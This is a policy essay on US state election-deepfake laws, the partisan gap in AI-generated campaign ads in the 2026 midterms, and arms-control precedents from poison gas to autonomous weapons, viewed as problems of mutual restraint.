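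### What the states passed

In 2019, Republican-controlled Texas and Democratic-controlled California passed the first American laws on election deepfakes. Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California barred deceptive recordings of candidates within 60 days of an election, but exempted those labeled as manipulated.

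Few states followed until generative AI became widely available. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of these laws, counted 20 states with laws by November 2024, 15 of which had passed them that year. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) put the number at 28 by July 2025. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reports that by August 2026, 29 states had laws in effect and federal courts had struck down those of two more, California and Hawaii.

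The timing of the laws fits a growing sense among politicians that they were vulnerable to deepfakes. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, paid for robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. Legislators then passed most of the early laws before the November election. They were acting on fears about what AI might do, since R Street later found little evidence that it had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people expected.

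Most of the laws are much weaker than a ban. Only Minnesota, Texas and Maryland prohibit political deepfakes, the first two for a set period before an election and Maryland all year. The other 26 states require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Many of the laws apply only near an election, for example within 45 days in Kentucky and 90 in Vermont.

Unlike a ban, a disclosure rule lets both parties keep using deepfakes as long as they label them. How much this reduces the benefit of using them depends on how voters react to the label. In a 2024 experiment with invented candidates, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that AI labels on attack ads hurt the candidate who ran the ad more than they protected the target. If that holds in real campaigns, a disclosure rule works mainly by reducing the gain from use, g.

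But a label does not stop anyone from running the ad. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad from Michigan's 2026 Senate race in which a political committee used AI to show the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, playing a board game with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The committee disclosed the use of AI in the ad, in writing and aloud.

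Enforcement usually falls to the victim. In most of the first 20 states, a candidate depicted in a fake can ask a court to stop its distribution, and 13 of those states rely entirely on civil penalties. The fines can be tiny compared with what campaigns spend. A bill that Montana considered in 2025 set a maximum fine of $500 for a first violation, though it allowed prison sentences for repeat offenders. In 2026, average spending on each AI-made ad that researchers identified was more than $600,000. An injunction is a more serious threat, but only if the court acts before most voters have seen the ad.

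### Who voted for the laws, and what they said

Support came from both parties. Of the first 20 states to pass laws on election deepfakes, Democrats controlled ten and Republicans eight, while Arizona and Wisconsin had Republican legislatures and Democratic governors. In 13 of the 20, more than 90% of the legislators who voted were in favour. Democrats controlled fewer states overall than Republicans, so a larger share of Democratic states passed laws.

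The pattern continued early in 2025. Of the votes cast on bills in Kentucky, Maryland, Montana, South Dakota and Virginia, 83% were in favour, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Only one Democrat had voted against any of that year's proposals. The closest vote was in the Virginia Senate, which passed its bill 22 to 18, so at least 17 of the 18 opponents there were Republicans. But Republicans hold large majorities in three of the five states, so the overall total could hardly have reached 83% unless most Republicans had voted yes.

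Ballotpedia's sponsorship figures are weaker evidence of agreement between the parties, because they cover laws on every kind of deepfake. Of the deepfake laws that states enacted between 2019 and July 2025, 83 had sponsors from both parties, 47 had only Democratic sponsors and 34 had only Republican ones. But of the 64 enacted in the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material and only eight with political communications. Parties can easily agree to punish fake pornography because neither gives up a campaign tactic by doing so.

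The early adopters don't fit insurance theory well. The theory predicts that the rules should appear first where neither party is sure of winning, because a party that almost always wins has little reason to fear losing office and less need for its opponents' restraint. But California and Texas acted first, and each had been under one party's control for years. Alabama, Hawaii and Idaho, also dominated by one party, were among the other early adopters.

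The theory works better if the rivals are individual politicians, since a Republican with a safe seat can still lose a primary. In 2024 the Florida legislator Alex Rizo told colleagues that "all of us are susceptible" to AI images made for negative purposes. Ilana Rubel, the Democratic leader in the Idaho House, said a cosponsor had been the victim of manipulated media in his last race, and warned that "this could happen to anybody on this committee". Rubel had also made a deepfake of a colleague to show how easy it was, but did not share it because it might do harm.

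These remarks come from Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, an analysis of 25 committee hearings. They are close to a statement of shared vulnerability. But Goldberg found that legislators talked less about harm to candidates' reputations than about voters' access to true information and their right to know when someone had manipulated a recording. Some, including Marc Berman, who promoted California's 2019 bill, talked about foreign interference.

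The resulting laws have a different emphasis. Goldberg found that their texts are heavily concerned with candidates' reputations. Sponsors said that existing defamation law did not protect candidates well enough. Under that law, a public figure generally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If the wording of the laws reflects legislators' motives, self-protection mattered more than the speeches suggest. But legislators may also have found harm to a candidate easier to define than harm to public debate.

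The laws are less useful against outsiders. Goldberg describes a website that impersonated Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and tried to convince people they could vote online. Federal investigators found that its creators were abroad and took the case no further. Berman's fear of foreign disinformation may have been justified, but a state law that lets candidates sue one another is a poor remedy.

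### One party used AI much more than the other

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. Its first count for the 2026 midterms, reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was $19.7 million as of late May. The total rose to just under $80 million by early September and $137 million by October 11, when the project had found 220 ads. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million.

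Republicans paid for most of these ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that, as of October, they had paid for 81% and Democrats for 12%. Deck attributes 90% to Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans were also spending more on advertising in general, but this explains only a small part of the difference, because they accounted for only about 58% of spending in Senate races in the two weeks to October 11 (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

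The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, according to *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), so its count misses any AI use that is subtle and unlabelled. If Democrats used AI mainly to touch up backgrounds while Republicans used it to caricature opponents, the count would exaggerate the gap between the parties' use of AI.

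The project also counts every ad known to be generated or enhanced with AI, and only some of these are deepfakes. One ad against Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. Others are harder to classify. In clips of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, a fake Talarico reads aloud posts from the social network X, which PolitiFact noted were real. A Republican ad in Pennsylvania went further, showing an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro boasting about political contributions from the data-centre industry.

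In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said they were using AI because it made ads cheaper and easier to produce, and the White House was setting an example with its own AI-generated posts. Democrats were betting that voters would punish fabricated content, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026).

Surveys give some support to that bet. In an October 2026 poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% said the same of imitating its own candidate's voice. But voters who call a tactic unacceptable may not vote against the party that uses it. Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke tested this in *Deceptive Uses of Artificial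 Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (2024), using a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in all. People strongly disliked deceptive uses and became more willing to stop AI development after reading about them, but they did not think much less of the party responsible.

If those experiments are a good guide to real elections, Democrats were giving up an advantage for little reward. People who dislike deepfakes direct that dislike at AI in general, while any benefit from the ad goes to the party that ran it. The size of that benefit is still unclear. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in late October that the effect on the election was yet to be seen.

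### What unequal use does to the common loss

When one party uses deepfakes more than the other, the condition of common loss may not hold for the heavier user. With the earlier numbers (g = 2 and h = 5), if only one party uses deepfakes, it gains 2 and its rival loses 5. A ban would take away that gain, so the user has no selfish reason to accept one.

The heavier user's interest in a ban, though, depends on what it expects the other party to do later. If it expects its rival to use deepfakes in a fraction r of future campaigns, its average payoff without a ban is 2 − 5r, which falls below zero once r passes 40%. Republicans would therefore have reason to want a rule if they thought Democrats would soon be using deepfakes about half the time, even if Democrats were hardly using them now.

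Democratic restraint makes that threat less believable. A party that holds back because it expects voters to punish whoever uses AI ads would also expect retaliation to hurt itself. However, the Democratic side still accounted for 14% of the spending that Wesleyan had identified by September, or about $11 million, so Democrats could expand their use quickly if they changed their minds. If they came to believe that Republican AI ads had won races in 2026, the two parties' exposure could become much more equal by 2028.

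The 2026 campaign is poor evidence of mutual restraint. Republicans abandoned their restraint and used AI widely, but Democrats mostly kept to theirs. If each side's behaviour had depended on the other's, their levels of use should have moved closer together. Campaigns were wary of AI before the midterms, but a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact attributes this to fear of how the media and the public would respond.

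Exposure was more equal within the Republican Party. In the 2026 primary for Kentucky's 4th congressional district, both sides used AI extensively, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). One ad showed deepfakes of Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ads supporting Massie showed the challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. The year before, Kentucky's House of Representatives had passed its bill on AI in elections with over 90% of the vote. Politicians in the same state thus supported a disclosure rule and still used AI against each other when a seat was at stake, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma.

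### Why Congress has not acted

The earlier federal bills had already failed when Republicans took control of Congress and the White House in January 2025. The lack of a federal law therefore can't be explained only by any advantage it gives the party in power, even though Republicans have controlled both since then and their side made most of the AI ads in 2026.

In May 2023 Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would have required political ads to disclose the use of AI. Neither chamber voted on it, according to Political Bytes (2026). Klobuchar also joined the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins in proposing a ban on deceptive AI recordings of federal candidates. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved that ban and another disclosure bill by 9 votes to 2, over Republican objections that the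 bills would restrict speech, but the full Senate passed neither.

Under insurance theory, conditions in that Congress favored agreement on a rule. Democrats narrowly held the Senate, Republicans narrowly held the House, and neither party could be confident about the next election. Known spending on AI ads was negligible. If uncertainty about the future were enough to produce a rule, that Congress should have passed one.

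The gap between the parties' use of AI was also too small at the time to convincingly explain the failure. Republicans may have foreseen an advantage. The Republican National Committee had released an ad made entirely of AI imagery a week before Clarke introduced the House bill, so Democrats may have seen the issue from the start as a problem with Republican conduct. But in 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign also used fake images to attack Trump, which should have reminded Republicans that they could be targeted by rivals in their own party. It seems more likely that many Republicans disliked government regulation of political speech before they had much to gain from AI, and that this attitude later made their campaigns less hesitant to use it.

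Unequal use better explains inaction in 2026, although these older objections remained. A good test would be whether Republican state legislators, who mostly supported the 2025 bills, became less supportive after their party's campaigns adopted AI. The number of states with laws rose quickly until mid-2025 and slowly afterwards. A fall in Republican support could explain the slowdown, but so could having fewer willing states left without laws, or legislators seeing courts strike laws down.

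Two other votes suggest that Congress will accept some regulation of deepfakes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have suspended state deepfake laws. Earlier that year Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. Only two members of the House voted against it. Neither party expected to win elections with such images, so the Act suggests that members of Congress will regulate deepfakes at least where doing so takes nothing away from their own campaigns. House Democrats were planning to propose a law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the chamber.

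### Incumbents, voters and judges

Legislators may simply have been protecting themselves. Most state laws allow a candidate to go to court over a fake, and the people who wrote them were all candidates. This is different from a bargain between rivals, because an incumbent who never intends to make deepfakes gives up nothing by restricting them. Self-protection would also explain why one-party states acted so early. But the laws also protect challengers, who need the protection too. Among the targets Solender lists, Jon Ossoff, Hochul and Shapiro were defending their offices, while El-Sayed, Talarico and the Kentucky candidate Zach Dembo sought offices they did not hold. Self-protection also doesn't easily explain why Congress, whose members are incumbents too, failed to pass a law.

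Public opinion explains some of the same facts more simply. When 95% of likely voters object to a practice, legislators risk little by voting against it, especially if the law only requires a label and few campaigns use the technology yet. On this view, legislators could support the laws without considering whether their rivals might use deepfakes against them. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, since the same voters elect Congress, which has not passed a similar law. But it helps explain why the state laws were so modest, why they passed by such large margins, and why support for them predicted so little about how parties would campaign.

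Opponents objected to the laws mainly on free speech grounds. Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed a bill for this reason in 2024, the only governor to reject one that year. R Street argues that courts and regulators would have to decide which political claims are true, and that voters might start to trust false content because it had no label. Republicans made most of these objections, and their party later gained most from the lack of regulation. But they were already making the free speech argument when AI ads barely existed, which suggests they were at least partly sincere.

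The courts influenced the form of the rules more than whether states adopted them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and made clear that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Most states chose to require disclosure with the risk of a similar ruling in mind. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a new California law that went further than the state's 2019 law, writing that it "unconstitutionally stifles the free and unfettered exchange of ideas". Most of the early states had already chosen disclosure by then, so the ruling mainly confirmed their cautious choice.

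California and Hawaii responded to their court defeats with laws that don't single out elections. California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general, and Hawaii prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. The demand for restrictions evidently survived the rulings. Because a court can block a restriction that both parties want, the absence of a ban doesn't show that the parties had no common interest in one.

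The surviving laws have had limited effect on disclosure. Only 27% of the AI ads that Wesleyan had found by October carried a disclaimer. The other 73% did not necessarily break the law, because some states require no label and many others require one only for deceptive depictions or close to an election. Georgia, for example, required no disclosure on the ads that showed Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. Even so, Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped campaigns from running AI ads without disclosure.

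### A direct promise between European parties

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it would not stop two American parties from promising each other to avoid deepfakes. But a pledge between parties or candidates would not bind outside groups, which accounted for 82% of the advertising money in Ohio's Senate race in early October 2026 and made many of the year's best-known AI ads.

On April 9, 2024, two months before the elections to the European Parliament, European parties signed a code of conduct on deceptive campaign content. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, had prepared the code with the backing of the European Commission. The parties promised to label AI-generated content and not to produce, use or spread deceptive recordings of candidates and officials, whether or not they used AI to make them. The code was voluntary and carried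 no penalties.

The code comes closer to the model of mutual restraint than any American state law, because no court could enforce it. Compliance depended on good faith, the embarrassment of being caught, or the fear that cheating would lead others to cheat. But the signatories were European federations, such as the European People's Party, while national parties ran most of the campaigns. A national party might never have discussed the code, let alone agreed to it.

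The evidence on compliance is patchy and mostly about labels. *Artificial Elections* (2024), a report by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, documents 51 cases of AI-generated imagery in the French campaigns for the European election and the parliamentary election weeks later. None of the images were labelled, and all came from far-right parties, including Marine Le Pen's National Rally. As in the United States two years later, one part of the political spectrum used the technology much more than the rest.

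Much of this imagery dramatised subjects such as immigration and did not show opponents saying things they had never said. French parties may have largely kept the more important promise while ignoring the one about labels. That would fit shared vulnerability, since faking a rival politician invites the rival to retaliate with a fake, while publishing an unlabelled picture of a crowd does not. It would fit equally well with the parties never having intended to fake their opponents. AI Forensics had no comparable election without a code, so its findings can't show whether the promise restrained any party.

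## When a rival's use costs more than one's own use gains: cases from arms control

Governments have tried to limit weapons for much longer than political parties have argued about deepfakes, so their record is a better test of the condition of common loss, which requires each side to expect to lose more from the other's use of a capability than it gains from its own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They found that rivals usually compete without limits, and asked what was different in the cases where limits held.

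### Why states restrict some weapons and keep others

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with what they call its "horribleness". A weapon is horrible in this sense if it causes especially cruel injuries, can't easily be used against soldiers without harming civilians, or threatens to upset the political or military order. They also describe desirability as a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to stop its adversaries from using it. That is nearly the same as comparing g with h, but horribleness is broader than h. A cruel weapon that only one side has is still horrible, but its owner isn't exposed to it and has only conscience or outside pressure as a reason to renounce it.

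A limit is feasible if states can agree on a clear line, keep to it in practice and check that others do, and if only a few countries need to join. Whether states can keep to the limit is easy to overlook. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to obey at first, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine, so following the rule was much more dangerous than its drafters had expected.

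Total bans have held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Simple rules have generally worked better, and the main exceptions are the Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow, which were complicated but needed only two parties and covered what each side built in peacetime. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little compared with the fear that the other side will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of their argument, cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

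Successful limits are mostly on weapons that armies can do without. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most of the world has given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the unique military value of nuclear weapons.

Some states still keep nuclear weapons despite the harm a rival's weapons could do to them, which is hard to explain with a model in which greater harm makes restraint easier. One reason is that nuclear weapons discourage attack, so a state benefits from owning them even if it never uses them. Another is that a state that secretly kept a few bombs after everyone else had disarmed could dictate terms, so detection would have to be almost perfect. Neither problem applies to a limit on use alone, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

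Explaining bans by military value can be circular, because people may infer that a weapon was never worth much from the fact that its ban held. The best evidence is therefore what officials believed at the time, and whether they changed their minds when the expected gains changed.

### Poison gas

In 1899 several European powers agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the agreement's wording did not cover. Britain and France soon used gas too, and both sides kept using it until the end of the war. Both sides were vulnerable to gas throughout, so vulnerability alone did not produce restraint. Lamberth and Scharre stress that nobody yet knew what gas could achieve, and that Germany hoped gas would win the war.

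By 1939 governments had a better idea of the payoffs of using gas. It had caused terrible injuries in the First World War without deciding the outcome, and armies now had masks, which reduced the gain from using it. Gas still had some value because, as the CNAS report points out, the mere threat of it forces soldiers to fight in protective gear, which restricts their breathing and vision and makes their shooting less accurate. But an army that used gas would soon have to fight in masks too, and the possible loss had grown because bombers could now carry gas to its country's cities.

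The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but allowed states to stockpile it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the rule. Their stockpiles made that threat credible, so the ban depended on each side having gas.

The major powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of Europe during the Second World War, though they considered it. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it, partly because they expected Germany to retaliate with gas.

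Germany had more to gain from using gas than the British knew. Its chemists had discovered nerve agents, which were much deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. In 1943, however, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies could probably make them too. Hitler might have held back anyway, since the Allies had plenty of mustard gas and increasing control of the air. But this is a good example of restraint that depended on a government's partly false belief about its own exposure.

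Armies used gas when their opponents could not retaliate in kind. Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, but from December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China from 1937 onwards. For Italy and Japan, the harm from a rival's use (h) was close to zero and the gain from their own use (g) was not, so the condition of common loss was not met.

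### Fear of retaliation or moral taboo?

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why governments held back gas in particular, since they also feared the bombing of their cities and bombed each other's anyway. In his view, decades of diplomacy had marked gas as a weapon that civilised nations did not use, and this stigma made leaders reluctant to use it and armies slow to prepare for it. Nina Tannenwald makes a related argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) about why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, even though its battlefield opponents had none.

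If a general taboo had restrained armies from using gas, it should have protected weak countries as well as strong ones. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China are evidence against such a taboo. Price can reply that the taboo covered only wars between nations that regarded each other as civilised, and that Italy and Japan did not see their victims that way. This makes the taboo hard to separate from fear of retaliation as an explanation, because the peoples that imperial powers looked down on usually also had no gas to retaliate with.

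The war between Germany and the Soviet Union helps to separate moral restraint from fear of retaliation. German leaders regarded Soviet citizens as racially inferior, starved prisoners of war by the million and murdered Jews in gas chambers, so respect for civilised warfare can hardly have restrained them. Yet the German army made no general use of gas against the Soviet army, which had large stocks of its own, and Churchill had promised to retaliate on the Soviets' behalf. Japan used gas repeatedly against Chinese forces but hardly at all against Americans, and in June 1942 President Roosevelt publicly threatened retaliation if it continued in China.

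The taboo explains American conduct late in the war better than fear of retaliation does. By 1945 Japan had little means of gassing Americans in return, and American officers had proposed using gas against the Japanese soldiers dug in on Iwo Jima. Roosevelt, who detested gas and had publicly promised never to use it first, reportedly refused. About 6,800 Americans died taking the island.

Price's comparison with bombing is also a fair challenge, since Britain and Germany both began the war by avoiding each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the limit on bombing was too easy to break by accident. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then launched the Blitz, which ended the restraint. A rule against all gas was simpler, and a navigation error was unlikely to break it. Bombing was also more attractive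 than gas because many air commanders thought it could win the war.

So fear of retaliation better explains which enemies armies gassed and which they spared. But the stigma probably helped too, by making "no gas" the obvious limit. Tannenwald's cases are harder to explain by exposure to retaliation, although American leaders during the Korean and Vietnam wars also had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond.

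### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles, and a country with a good one might hope to strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. One side's defence would therefore harm the other by making its deterrent less reliable. If both built defences, each would add missiles to overwhelm the other's, and both might spend a great deal of money and end up as exposed as before.

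The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two missile defense sites each, later reduced to one. Rivals usually have less need of an agreement when they can protect themselves, but these two agreed to leave their populations vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to attack.

The usual account describes only some of the people who made the treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes agreements meant to disarm from those meant to make deterrence more stable and those meant to gain an advantage, and he shows that American officials wanted both stability and advantage. In a May 1969 memo to President Nixon, his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped for an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

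William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them. Melvin Laird and David Packard, who led the Defense Department, thought American electronics and computing would produce a far better system than the Soviets could build, and they wanted twelve sites. But in August 1969 the first phase of the programme survived a Senate vote only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon, and began to support strict limits that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress allowed the United States.

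Their change of mind fits the condition of common loss very well, though it does not suggest concern for stability. They no longer expected to gain from a weapon that Congress would not fund, while a Soviet system could still harm them, even though they feared it no more than before. When Senate debates in the summer of 1970 suggested that Congress might pay for more sites, they regretted the American offer, which the Soviets had already accepted in principle. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. It later proposed to place thousands of interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

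The final treaty still gave Laird and Packard something, because it let the United States keep a site, gain experience running it, keep researching new technologies, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Maurer argues that the bargain worked because its American supporters were thinking about different time frames. Smith and Rogers got permanent limits on a weapon they thought would always be dangerous, while Laird and Packard got a pause until politics at home improved.

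There is much less evidence about Moscow. The Soviets rejected President Johnson's first proposal for limits in the 1960s but quickly agreed to low limits in 1970. Either fear of American technology or the cost of competing with it would explain this change, but Maurer warns that few Soviet documents are available.

The treaty lasted three decades. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states. The comparison of gains and losses that had made the treaty attractive to Washington now favoured leaving it. The expected gain from defences had risen because there were new attackers to defend against, and the expected loss had fallen because a weakened Russia seemed unlikely to start another arms race.

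### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate, adopted a protocol prohibiting the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was already advertising one, so some governments were giving up weapons that were close to service.

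States gave up little by agreeing to the protocol against lasers designed to blind permanently. It still permits "dazzlers", which blind temporarily, and lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance. A dazzler can stop an enemy soldier from aiming and has much the same effect on the battlefield as a blinding laser, so permanent blindness added little military advantage. The possible loss was larger, because blinding lasers could become cheap and portable, and any army's soldiers could be their victims.

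This makes the protocol a clear case of common loss, but it is weak evidence that exposure caused the ban. Revulsion at deliberately blinding people would have led to the same rule, and when a weapon offers so little, even a weak motive of either kind is enough to ban it. Scharre and Lamberth remark that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one, which suggests that the strength of the revulsion did not come from a calculation of harm.

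The drafters of the protocol on blinding lasers banned lasers meant to blind and set no limit on power or wavelength, so they didn't have to predict how lasers would develop. But a state can easily deny that its lasers are meant to blind. The CNAS report suggests in a note that if armies at war used lasers for permitted purposes and blinded people by accident, deliberate blinding would soon follow, much as the bombing of cities did. No major war has yet tested the protocol in that way.

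### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and at times the two leaders negotiated through public radio broadcasts. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link. It left both arsenals unchanged, so each side gave up almost nothing to reduce the chance of a war that neither wanted.

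The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved its value during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for American intervention in the war. Both governments had good reason to want Moscow to have this information.

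The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required a little more of the United States and the Soviet Union. Their ships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, ships had to keep a safe distance from the vessels they were watching and signal their intentions, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side.

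Unlike the hotline, these rules restricted behaviour that had some use. Harassment could drive a rival's ships away from an exercise or reveal how its crews reacted, so each navy had a small incentive to cheat. But the gain was minor compared with the risk of sinking a ship by accident and starting a crisis. Captains could also see a violation as it happened, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Neither navy wanted fewer ships, and the agreement was probably possible because it did not limit their number, what they carried or where they sailed.

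Neither arrangement shows that exposure leads rivals to give up weapons. Both governments went on building missiles after 1963 and warships after 1972.

### Autonomous weapons

In November 2026, members of the convention that had banned blinding lasers met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On November 21 they agreed only that a group of experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block a treaty that most of the others want.

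In September the members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the United States and Russia both opposed a commitment to binding rules. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quotes a senior diplomat who thought the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, with support from Russia, India and Turkey. American officials were already calling a ban premature in 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023).

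The condition of common loss could explain who wanted a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. None is among the leading developers of military AI, so they would lose little under a ban and might be protected by it. The opponents were mostly countries that make such weapons or expect to. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts about 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The supporters may also believe that machines should not decide whom to kill, and we can't tell from their votes which motive mattered more.

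Official statements suggest that the United States and Russia both expect to gain a lot from autonomous weapons. In 2020 the United States told the Geneva talks that one of the main challenges was how to use the technology to achieve humanitarian and security benefits. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Autonomous weapons are especially attractive in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, because a drone that can find its own target does not need the link.

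Both countries are exposed as well. Ukraine attacks Russian forces with drones every day, and cheap drones threaten expensive American ships and bases. Their opposition might mean that they think their gains exceed their losses, or that they would prefer a world without these weapons but doubt a treaty would achieve it. A drone that needs an operator can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could convert the first into the second with a software update after inspectors had left. If only honest countries obeyed a ban, they would give up their own gains and still face most of the harm.

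The public arguments of the United States and Russia fit the first explanation somewhat better. Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the opponents say existing humanitarian law is sufficient. A government that wanted a ban but thought it unenforceable would be more likely to complain about verification or propose ways to improve it. Still, diplomats don't always give their real reasons, and the two governments may well hold both views.

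It is odd, though, that two rivals both expect to benefit. In the earlier example of a capability that favours whichever side turns out to be strong, an actor opposes a ban only if it thinks its chance of being strong is above 5/6. If exactly one of two rivals can be strong, they can't both be right about that. Either one of them is overconfident, or they are not mainly thinking of each other. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the United States has fought most of its recent wars against much weaker opponents, and both countries may compare themselves with the many states and armed groups whose weapons are less advanced. Russia's experience in Ukraine shows the risk in this reasoning, because a smaller opponent has answered its drones with drones of its own.

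Blinding lasers were banned in 1995 under the same convention and the same consensus rule, but armies did not yet rely on them and had a good substitute. By 2026 armies had used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and nothing else does quite the same job when jamming cuts off the operator. Lamberth and Scharre argue that a weapon can be easier to ban before armies depend on it. If so, two more years of drafting may make a broad ban harder to reach, unless armies find, as they did with gas, that these weapons gain them less than they had hoped.

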